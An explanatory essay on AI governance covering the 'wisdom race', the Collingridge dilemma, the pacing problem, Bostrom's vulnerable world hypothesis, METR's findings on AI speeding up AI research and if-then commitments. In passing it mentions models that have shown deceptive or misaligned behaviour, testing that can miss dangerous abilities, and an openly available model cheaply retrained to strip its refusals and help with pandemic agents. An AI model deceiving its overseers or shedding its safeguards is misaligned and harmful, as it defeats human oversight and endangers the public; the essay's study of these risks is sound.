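# Wise Institutions for Governing Powerful AI: The Argument and the Objections

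## The argument in outline and where it came from

AI governance is the use of laws, public agencies, company rules and agreements between states to direct how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many people in the field hold that AI can go well only under institutions wise enough and fast enough to steer it. A wise institution here means one that reliably chooses good ends, foresees consequences, restrains itself and corrects its mistakes. Hardly anyone objects to the idea of such an institution, but there is disagreement about whether people could build one, and what would happen if the result were powerful but not wise.

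The argument has a simple skeleton:

1. AI gives great power to whoever controls it.
2. Great power used without wisdom ends in disaster.
3. Markets and present institutions do not supply enough wisdom.
4. So people must build institutions able to steer AI.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026) conveys how powerful AI could become by asking readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would have some 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, taking ten steps for every one that the rest of the world can take. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the few companies building frontier AI, and in January 2026 he thought such a system might be only a year or two away, though perhaps considerably further. He worries about what the geniuses might want, and that a dictator or a rogue company might own them.

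Premise 2 is false if taken literally, because people have used great power foolishly many times and civilisation has survived. Its defenders mean something weaker and more plausible, which is that some mistakes leave no chance to try again, and a society that keeps gaining the power to make such mistakes will probably make one eventually unless its judgement also improves. Premise 3 is comparative, because how much wisdom is enough depends on how much power there is to manage.

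Premises 1 to 3 show at most that the institutions are needed. To justify a programme for building them, the argument must also assume that people can build them, and that the institutions will not themselves have power without wisdom once they hold power over AI. A critic can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion by denying either assumption.

### From Russell's race to Tegmark's

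The argument is much older than modern AI. In November 1949 the philosopher Bertrand Russell lectured to the Royal Society of Medicine in London on whether a scientific society can be stable. In the lecture, which became the last chapter of *The Impact of Science on Society* (Russell, 1952), he described a race between humanity's growing skill at finding means and its "folly as to ends". He reasoned that if people want foolish things, getting better at achieving them makes matters worse. Humanity had survived because it was too ignorant and incompetent to destroy itself, he argued, and science was taking that protection away.

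Russell also thought that political wisdom was losing its usual source. Elders had once earned respect by slowly gathering experience, but he thought the lessons now went out of date as fast as anyone learned them. His drastic remedy was a single world government with a monopoly of armed force. His other conditions included general prosperity, a low birth rate and power spread as widely as possible without bringing down the political and economic framework. The hard part is combining widely spread power with a monopoly of force, and apart from a few words on federalism, he leaves that to his radio lectures.

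Russell predicted that without his remedy, a world government, war would drag civilisation down until science itself was extinct. More than seventy years later there is no world government, and science is still widely practised. A defender can reply that the world has been lucky, and may well be right, but it is hard to tell luck apart from institutions that worked better than Russell believed they could.

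In *Pale Blue Dot*, Carl Sagan (1994) told much the same story about imagined civilisations on other planets. Some limit what anyone may do with their science, and they survive, while the rest perish. The cosmologist Max Tegmark (2016), in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, gave the idea the name now used in debates about AI, the "wisdom race" between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. He explains that wisdom could once fall behind and catch up later, as when people invented fire before fire extinguishers, and cars before seat belts and driving schools. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI, Tegmark argues, society has to get things right the first time because it may not get a second chance.

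Tegmark differs from Russell on why wisdom lags. Russell blamed folly, and behind it hatred and rivalry. Tegmark, crediting the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, blames incentives. He argues that the world gets stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone, although everyone would be better off if all changed together. His examples include overfishing and global warming. If Tegmark is right, things can go badly without anyone being foolish, and it might be enough for an institution to change the incentives, for example by imposing binding rules on every company at once. But on Russell's account, whoever writes those rules will bring the same hatred and rivalry to the job.

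Later versions of the argument keep its structure but differ on what humanity lacks. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) wrote that wisdom "lags dangerously behind" power, and that humanity lacks maturity, coordination and foresight. Amodei doubts that social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield the power AI is about to give them. Yet he is wary of moving straight from that doubt to strong government. He says that regulations commonly backfire, especially when technologies change fast, and he prefers limited rules now, with heavier ones if firmer evidence of danger arrives.

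### The objection in *Icarus*

Russell had published the main objection a generation before he described the race. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had written a hopeful essay about science called *Daedalus*. Russell (1924) replied in *Icarus or The Future of Science* that long experience of statesmen had made him sceptical, and that he feared science would "promote the power of dominant groups" instead of making people happy. He argued that science lets people in power carry out their purposes more fully, which is good if the purposes are good, but he thought that in his own time they were mostly bad.

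He thought a series of inventions had made large organisations easier to run from the centre, and that real democratic control had shrunk even where the forms of democracy spread. Before the telegraph, a provincial governor or an ambassador decided most things alone, because orders from the capital came too late. With the telegraph the capital could send orders in time, and with railways it could send troops if anyone disobeyed. The popular press and state schooling also made opinion more uniform.

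The essay makes two further points that apply directly to proposals for wise overseers. Russell observed that reformers imagine people like themselves will administer the reform, when in practice the average official does. The scientists who favoured eugenics (selective human breeding) pictured scientists in charge of it, and socialists pictured a socialist state full of idealists. His other point implies that people already need some wisdom to build the thing that is supposed to supply it. Suppose physiologists discovered an injection that made rulers benevolent. They could save the world by kidnapping every head of government and administering it, but they would have to take it themselves first, since otherwise they would sell their skill for titles and fortunes.

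Russell still concluded that the "only solid hope" lay in one group, perhaps the United States, dominating the world and slowly turning its dominance into an orderly world government. He expected that government to be cruel at first and to soften as its rulers came to feel secure. His hope depends entirely on this softening, but he offers no real evidence for it. In the last sentence of the essay he wonders whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable. He thus makes the case for steering institutions and the case against them within a few lines of each other, and does not resolve the conflict.

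### What wisdom is, and what an institution may lack

The argument relies heavily on the word "wisdom", which Russell breaks into parts in *Knowledge and Wisdom*. He begins with a sense of proportion, the ability to consider all the important factors in a problem and give each its due weight. Specialists may well lack it, as when medical research cuts infant deaths across whole continents and unintentionally leaves too little food. A wise person also has some grasp of what human life is for and avoids pursuing goals that nobody can attain, such as those of the alchemists. Russell says the essence of wisdom is to escape "the tyranny of the here and now" as far as possible and to approach impartiality, which no one fully reaches.

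Russell was describing people. An organisation has no feelings to widen, so the definition of a wise institution restates his qualities as conduct, namely choosing good ends and foreseeing consequences. The other half of the definition, self-restraint and the correction of mistakes, comes more from the fears in *Icarus* than from this essay. The definition includes the word "reliably" because the institution must act wisely even when average officials run it, so an agency that is wise only under its founder does not qualify.

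It helps to separate four things that an institution may lack, because people who call an institution unwise often mean only one of them.

- **Speed.** It decides after the matter is settled.
- **Competence.** It does not understand what it oversees, or cannot carry out what it decides.
- **Good ends.** It serves itself, a faction or the industry it was meant to watch.
- **Legitimacy.** The people under its decisions do not accept that it is entitled to make them.

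Speed and competence are largely a matter of governance capacity, which is the staff, knowledge, legal power and pace an institution needs to make decisions and have them obeyed. Money and training can provide much of this capacity but not good ends. An institution with plenty of capacity and bad ends is worse than a weak one, which is Russell's point about skill and folly applied to the overseer.

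The Luddites show that a government can have capacity without legitimacy. Peter French tells their story in his foreword to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert. From November 1811, skilled weavers in the English Midlands smashed textile machines, about 1,100 of them in three months. They said they opposed only "machinery hurtful to commonality", by which they seem to have meant technology that damaged the common good and over which ordinary people had no say. The government responded quickly and forcefully. It made machine-breaking a capital offence and sent in the army, and at least 24 Luddites were hanged. But the weavers had no reason to think that the state was deciding on their behalf.

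### The Collingridge dilemma

Even an institution with all four qualities would face a problem of timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become, in his words, "costly and slow", because factories, habits and whole industries have grown up around the technology, and the owners of these businesses resist change.

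Many writers quote Collingridge's dilemma but not his remedy, which Genus and Stirling (2018) revisit in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge put little trust in foresight, so he wanted decisions that would do little damage if they proved wrong: small units, low fixed costs, short lead times, several options kept open, and constant monitoring to catch errors early. He distrusted experts, whom he thought too optimistic and too close to the large organisations that commission them, and he favoured bargaining among disparate groups that each hold a veto. Genus and Stirling note that he never said how to determine who counts as affected, or how weak groups would get a hearing against strong ones.

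Collingridge's advice conflicts with Tegmark's view that people must get AI right the first time and so can't rely on trial and error. If Collingridge is right, nobody can know enough to do that, and people should avoid any commitment that cannot be made in small steps. Applied to the overseers, his advice ranks brilliance below correctability, which is the ease with which people can notice and reverse an institution's errors or replace its leaders.

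In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson reviews some forty years of risk management and argues that the dilemma is less severe in practice than it sounds. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory still emits known pollutants, which regulators know how to measure and limit, even if they usually start late. Nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the clearest case of his dilemma, has turned out far safer than its critics expected. The United States has had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with zero projected deaths from radiation. Parson attributes this record to a small number of competent operators running a small number of plants with layers of precaution built in.

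Parson finds that the hard cases are those in which harm comes about in a new way or depends on how people respond to the technology, or in which the capability is diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI seems to fit all of these descriptions. But the most capable models come from a handful of companies, which makes them a little more like reactors than cars. The comparison is only suggestive, because models, unlike reactors, can be copied.

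### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and the bodies that oversee it. It differs from Collingridge's dilemma in that a regulator may know exactly what is wrong and still act years too late. The label comes from an Arizona State University project that led to a 2011 book. In his chapter of that book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argues that the gap is widening from both sides, because technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, getting slower. As a result, some activities fall under obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

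Part of the problem is that some laws assume conditions won't change. In 1990 the US Congress tied escalating penalties for smoggy states to the ozone limit then in force, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the penalties no longer made sense, and years of litigation and repair followed. Marchant's other cases are simply about delay. A 1958 law, the Delaney Clause, banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could do that, and Congress did not do so until 1996. In the Microsoft antitrust case, the appeals court remarked that it was judging conduct six years old, a very long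 time in computing.

Marchant himself calls such evidence anecdotal and says that scholars dispute how far rulemaking has slowed. The examples also don't all show the same defect. The food regulators understood the science and were ready to act, but they lacked the legal power. Speed also has drawbacks. Marchant quotes a RAND Corporation analysis according to which governments must either respond faster, and risk acting without enough thought, or see their influence over technology shrink.

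He sees two ways out: slow the science, or make the law more adaptable. He thinks history makes the first very unlikely for anything with economic or military value, so he puts his effort into the second. His co-editor Braden Allenby agrees that the world needs new institutional mechanisms, and judged in 2011 that the working capability was "virtually nil". But Allenby also says that the Soviet economy failed because a central planner could not manage the complexity of modern industry, while decentralised markets coped far better. His example is a problem for anyone who wants a single body to steer AI.

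### Where the positions divide

People who accept that AI brings more power than present institutions can handle disagree about what to do. Some want stronger public bodies, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that certain technologies could leave civilisation needing far stronger ones than it has. Others would slow frontier AI until oversight catches up, the option Marchant set aside. Their critics share the fear in *Icarus* and see a central controller as the greater danger. Many of them would rather rely on ordinary law and on many independent defenders and overseers who can check one another. People in all these groups also disagree about whether experts, citizens chosen by lot or AI systems themselves should decide.

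They disagree on three questions. Can anyone trust the proposed overseers with the power they would need? Can people build the institutions before the technology makes them obsolete? Could anyone tell in advance whether a particular institution was wise?

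## Why powerful technology might need stronger and wiser institutions

People who want stronger institutions tend to make three separate arguments as if they were one. The first is about what people might invent, the second is about how fast they will invent it, and the third is about who has any reason to pay for safety. A reader can reject one and still accept another.

### The urn of inventions

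In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea or invention. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy, and adds that a ball cannot be put back once it is drawn.

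To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom retells the history of the atomic bomb with one change. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In Bostrom's version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly keep that secret, because he would have to tell his colleagues why they should stop publishing. A government could close every physics department, but some of the students it sent home would work out the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, though probably only after several cities had been destroyed. In the scenario that Bostrom calls optimistic, police raid homes at will and execute people on the spot for owning forbidden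 materials.

"Easy nukes" are impossible as far as anyone knows, but people are poor judges of which technologies will prove possible. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy and said the atomic bomb would "never go off". Nielsen observes that the Hiroshima bomb does sound absurd to anyone who doesn't know the relevant physics.

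The hypothesis itself is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has by then left its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom gives that condition three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly condemn.
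- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- The world holds many actors with the usual human range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He distinguishes four ways it could happen.

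| Vulnerability | Illustration | Who does the damage | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups with very unusual motives | Preventive policing in every country |
| Type 2a | "Safe first strike": nuclear weapons that reward whoever fires first | A few powerful actors, usually states, with ordinary motives | Global governance |
| Type 2b | "Worse global warming": a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Vast numbers of people, each doing slight harm for ordinary gain | Global governance that makes every state regulate |
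| Type 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment that destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who misjudge the risk | More caution, provided nobody less cautious follows |

Bostrom discusses AI only briefly in the paper. He mentions a race to build superintelligence as a possible Type 2a case, in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless. AI might also matter by helping people make other discoveries and inventions faster.

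### Four remedies

In principle, people could protect a vulnerable world through restrictions on technology, changes in what people want, extremely effective preventive policing, or effective global governance. Bostrom thinks that only policing and global governance would help against a wide range of black balls, including ones nobody has foreseen.

Restricting technology in general would mean halting invention almost everywhere, which Bostrom considers unrealistic. He thinks success would itself be a catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He finds it more sensible to discourage particular lines of research, such as separating uranium isotopes with lasers, and to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, a policy known as differential technological development.

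Reducing the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might do little to lower the risk from Type 1 technologies. Bostrom suggests that halving that number would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be. It might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone, and he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving a number moves it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten (the logarithm of 2), which is 5 to 10 per cent of the range if the uncertainty covers three to six powers of ten. Motives matter far more when only a few states have the dangerous ability. For example, a first-strike advantage would be much less alarming between countries that regard each other as Finland and Sweden do.

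The remaining way to stop individuals is policing. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by any threat of punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each could destroy one city, and police caught 99 per cent of them in time, the world would still lose 80 cities. Policing would have to be even more reliable if a single success were enough for disaster, as it might be with an engineered pandemic. Even if police had a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each of the 8,000, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 55 per cent (1 − 0.9999^8,000).

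The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and it covers only motive, while attackers also need skill. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders set out to bring about the apocalypse, had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists. It made repeated attacks with chemical and biological weapons and killed dozens of people, far fewer than it wanted. Nielsen worries that advanced AI would make groups like this more competent.

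Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficiently reliable policing might look like. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings in real time and flags suspicious activity, and officers step in when needed. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output. But even perfect domestic policing would not restrain a state that was itself the danger, and a single state that refused to police its citizens could put everyone else at risk. Bostrom therefore thinks some vulnerabilities also require a global authority that can make states comply.

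Bostrom argues that waiting for a black ball to appear before building these institutions could leave too little time. A dangerous technology might be used within hours or days of its discovery, too soon for anyone to negotiate a treaty or build a reliable surveillance system. Even decades of effort during the Cold War brought only limited disarmament, although both sides accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them. Bostrom suggests starting with smaller measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials, but warns that these cover only some of the possible cases.

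### A century in a decade

The problem of timing gets much worse if invention speeds up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring about a century of technological change in a decade. AI systems would do more and more of the work of improving AI, and the improved systems would supply research labour to the rest of science far faster than universities can train people. Governments, courts and electorates would not automatically speed up as much. If the last hundred years had happened ten times as fast, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have shrunk to about 31 hours, but the people making the decisions would have needed just as much sleep. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that advanced AI could help with many of the resulting problems, but they don't think people can leave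 everything to it, because some important choices will come before it is ready.

The pace of AI progress shows how far an ordinary law could fall behind. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which a model should succeed half the time. It measures how hard the task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR (2026) found in its original data that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a faster doubling time of four months.

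An ability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over *T* months. If a law takes 36 months from first draft to enforcement, the ability grows about 35-fold in that time with a doubling time of seven months, and 512-fold with a doubling time of four. If models could manage one-hour tasks when drafting began, then by the time officials could enforce the law, they would manage 35-hour tasks (most of a working week) in the slower case and 512-hour tasks (about three months of full-time work) in the faster one. To keep growth to 35-fold at the faster pace, the legislature would have to have the law in force in less than 21 months.

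These multiples are easy to over-interpret, because the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. Models do worse on messier work, and a task 35 times as long is not 35 times as dangerous. By May 2026 METR was also warning that its existing tasks gave unreliable readings above 16 hours, and both results exceed that limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so judgement does not seem to be doubling every few months.

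Even so, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month while major laws typically take years, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with guidance from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report gives the example of rules that apply to a model once its training has used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which such a threshold does not count. International rules face further delays because negotiations also take years and countries act at different times (*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, 2026).

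Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act before they understand the risks may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, with the added difficulty that a bad rule can become as hard to remove as a bad technology.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

MacAskill and Moorhouse's feedback loop would have to begin inside the AI companies, and METR has looked for it there. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from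 March 2024 to October 2025.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

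Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean that legislators can see the conclusion and only part of the case for it.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through more computing power and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model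 where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must get four to nine times as much done. New ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which leads Cotra to a rough figure of ten. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve. Each step in Cotra's estimate adds an assumption, and she says the true number could be much higher or lower.

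Her larger worry is that each better model speeds up work on the next. METR measured this acceleration on a different scale from the time horizon, so it doesn't justify halving the four-month doubling time. Doing so would imply that an ability grows about 262,000-fold during a 36-month law, and a number that large mainly shows that the extrapolation is no longer useful.

METR's assessment makes the speed argument the best supported of the three, at least in its modest form. Frontier AI is improving faster than legislatures act, and AI itself is probably contributing to the pace. It is much less clear that this will bring a century of progress in a decade. METR studied one company, mostly on tasks with clear answers, whereas medicine and engineering depend on experiments that take time. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, expects superintelligent AI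 to remove many of these bottlenecks and then run into new ones. Even change two or three times as fast as before would strain institutions that already lag.

### Who supplies safety

Nielsen treats safety as something a society can supply well or badly. He argues that markets supply enough of it when a product harms its buyers quickly and visibly. For example, by his account, three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in the first year. Sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers studied the failures and built much safer aircraft. Markets supply too little safety when harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over people who never bought the product, as with asbestos, leaded petrol and carbon emissions.

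Refrigerators show how a market can remove an obvious danger and introduce a hidden one. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. These damaged the ozone layer, and scientists took decades to understand the damage. Governments then agreed to phase CFCs out under the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer, had spent years looking for substitutes and stood to profit from selling them, which helped a great deal. Nielsen wonders whether the treaty would have succeeded if the company had fought it.

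He thinks AI safety divides in the same way. Customers want a chatbot that follows instructions and does not insult them, so companies pay for that. But nobody can sell protection against a pandemic that a stranger might design with the help of AI. Bengio and colleagues likewise write that many of the harms fall on third parties, and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

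Nielsen therefore thinks the deeper problem with a superintelligent system is the power it gives whoever uses it, though public debate usually centres on whether it would escape human control. A perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage in the service of a dictator or a doomsday cult. Developers can train their models to refuse such requests, but he expects that protection to erode, because others will build models without it or strip it out. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model so that it gave far more help with making pandemic agents. Nielsen also argues that research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend, brings dangerous capabilities closer by making AI easier to sell.

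Readers of Nielsen's talk raised some good objections. One suggested aligning AI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions cannot handle. Scientists have sometimes seen dangers early, as they did with nuclear chain reactions, and a superintelligent system should be better at this than they are. Another reader argued that slowing dangerous technologies and building defences only delays the danger, and that the one stable solution would be a truly aligned superintelligence, although it would also have to dissolve existing institutions, which would resist. The first suggestion works only if everyone with a powerful system adopts the principle, and ensuring that would require an institution. Nielsen's claim that alignment is not enough is well supported. His stronger claim, that much alignment work makes things worse, depends on how much that work speeds up development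 and how much aligned systems help with defence, neither of which he measures.

Nielsen concedes that people have usually let new technologies spread and fixed the problems as they appeared, and that this has worked for thousands of inventions. He expects it to keep working with AI in the short term, so people who worry will keep looking wrong. He may be right, but then a run of good years would be only weak evidence against his view, and sceptics can fairly ask what stronger evidence would look like.

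### From needing an institution to having a wise one

Bostrom says his argument depends on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which he considers an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The case for surveillance and global governance is therefore roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Nielsen proposes an opposing "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such near-inevitable ruin is extremely unlikely even if the world stays semi-anarchic, and he sees a range of positions in between. Nobody has a good way of choosing among them. The answer depends partly on physics and partly on what defences people already have when a dangerous invention arrives.

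In the paper, Bostrom also deliberately says almost nothing about the downsides of strong governance, because he thinks people already know them. He warns readers not to take his silence as a sign that the downsides are weak, and the few he lists are serious. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and if a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival left to show that life could be better. The economist Robin Hanson and the writer Maxwell Tabarrok are among those who have replied to him.

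A rough calculation shows how much the case for strong governance depends on the risk of tyranny. Let *p* be the chance that the world is vulnerable, *r* the share of the danger that strong governance would remove, and *q* the chance that the governance itself turns into a lasting tyranny. If the two disasters are equally bad, building such governance is worthwhile only when *p* × *r* is greater than *q*. If, for illustration, *p* is 10 per cent and *r* is one half, a 5 per cent chance of tyranny cancels the whole benefit. Bostrom would add that *q* should count only the extra risk, since a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. The institution's wisdom affects both *r* and *q*, because foolish overseers would remove less of the danger and be more likely to become tyrants.

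Yet the vulnerable world hypothesis is an argument for more capable institutions, and hardly at all for wiser ones. Bostrom grants that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough in theory for one superpower to become dominant and impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, even by means that are not fully legitimate. This is close to the hope Russell expressed in *Icarus*, and it has the same gap, since a government that can stop a catastrophe is not necessarily good or even sensible.

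Expertise does not guarantee good judgement either. The Americans who ran the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had ample money, authority and technical skill, but they made a basic error. Their scientists assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction, and predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, and at most 8. The isotope did contribute, so the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, and its fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

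Bostrom avoids part of this problem by asking only for the power to suppress acts that a very large majority already condemns. Police don't need much wisdom to see that they should stop someone from blowing up a city. But people strongly disagree about whether building more capable AI is dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, have warned that it could end in catastrophe. Nielsen recounts that Yann LeCun, another winner, has called discussion of the risk to human existence "preposterous". An institution with the power to halt AI development would have to decide who is right, or what to do while nobody knows.

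## Proposals for institutions that can keep up with AI

For a government to respond to a new danger, somebody has to notice it, decide what to do, write a rule and get people to obey it. Most proposals for keeping up with AI would finish some of these steps before the danger appears, or give them to somebody faster than legislators. Few try to make legislators do all the steps faster. Four designs divide the steps in different ways.

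| Design | Who sets the goal | Who writes the detailed rule | Who checks | How long a change takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | The company, or a legislature once the commitment becomes law | The company at first, regulators later | The company's testers, ideally with outside auditors | Safeguards can start when test results arrive; a company can rewrite its own policy at will |
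| Goal-setting law | The legislature | A technical agency | The agency | Months to years for each binding rule |
| Regulatory market | The government | Licensed private regulators | Private regulators check companies, and the government checks the regulators | As long as a private regulator needs to revise its methods; longer if the goal changes |
| California's verification bodies | The legislature, through existing state law | The verifiers propose methods, and a state agency sets criteria for verifiers | A verifier, if a company hires one | First criteria due by January 2028, then regular revision |

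### Deciding before the danger appears

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes rules under which a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or even further development until they are ready. People who disagree about whether AI will ever be able to guide a novice through building a biological weapon can still agree on such a rule, because it brings protection soon if the capability arrives soon and requires little beyond the cost of testing if it never does. Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea in 2023. He is married to the president of Anthropic, which has a policy of this type, and through her has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

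In his main example, the tripwire, meaning the ability that triggers the rule, is being able to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model crosses the tripwire, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably keeps a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also keep the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do this should not even store the model.

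Nobody can test for this ability directly, because that would mean asking volunteers to build weapons. Researchers could set people a similar laboratory task with a harmless pathogen, but that is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of a future model in a chat channel, see where novices most need help, and turn the transcripts into automatic tests. The most common tests are simpler still, such as questions about biology. Testers make these easier than the real task so that a model that fails them probably can't do the real task either, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a model can. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards start when test results suggest a model is close to having the ability.

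Because the arguing is done in advance, the remaining delay is the time needed to run the tests and apply the safeguards. Governments could bind themselves in the same way. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes triggers inside public agencies that would automatically bring in independent review, tighter access or suspension, with a reassessment of the whole arrangement every three or six months.

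But a tripwire can measure the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A model may look harmless because testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or look dangerous because it memorised similar problems. A model's size may be an even worse guide to risk. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024, objecting that it set strict standards by size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

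Karnofsky replies that testers should measure the ability itself and try hard to draw it out, and that everyone should treat the present tests as prototypes. He warns that many of them could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. A badly chosen tripwire can still do some good, since some safeguards, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, help against many threats.

Even a well-chosen tripwire achieves nothing if people ignore it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a rule written in 2020 that would pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour, and development has continued. Nobody had committed to this rule, but the example suggests how easily people get used to something they once thought would make them stop.

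Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. He even allows companies to drop early commitments if a rival that ignores them is close to building more capable models, so in a tight race one defector could release every other company. He hoped that regulators could begin to take over once the methods had matured, which he thought might happen as soon as late 2026.

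### Goals in the law, details from an agency

A legislature can set the goal in law and let a technical agency write and revise the details, so that regulators don't have to wait for legislators the way American food regulators had to wait for Congress.

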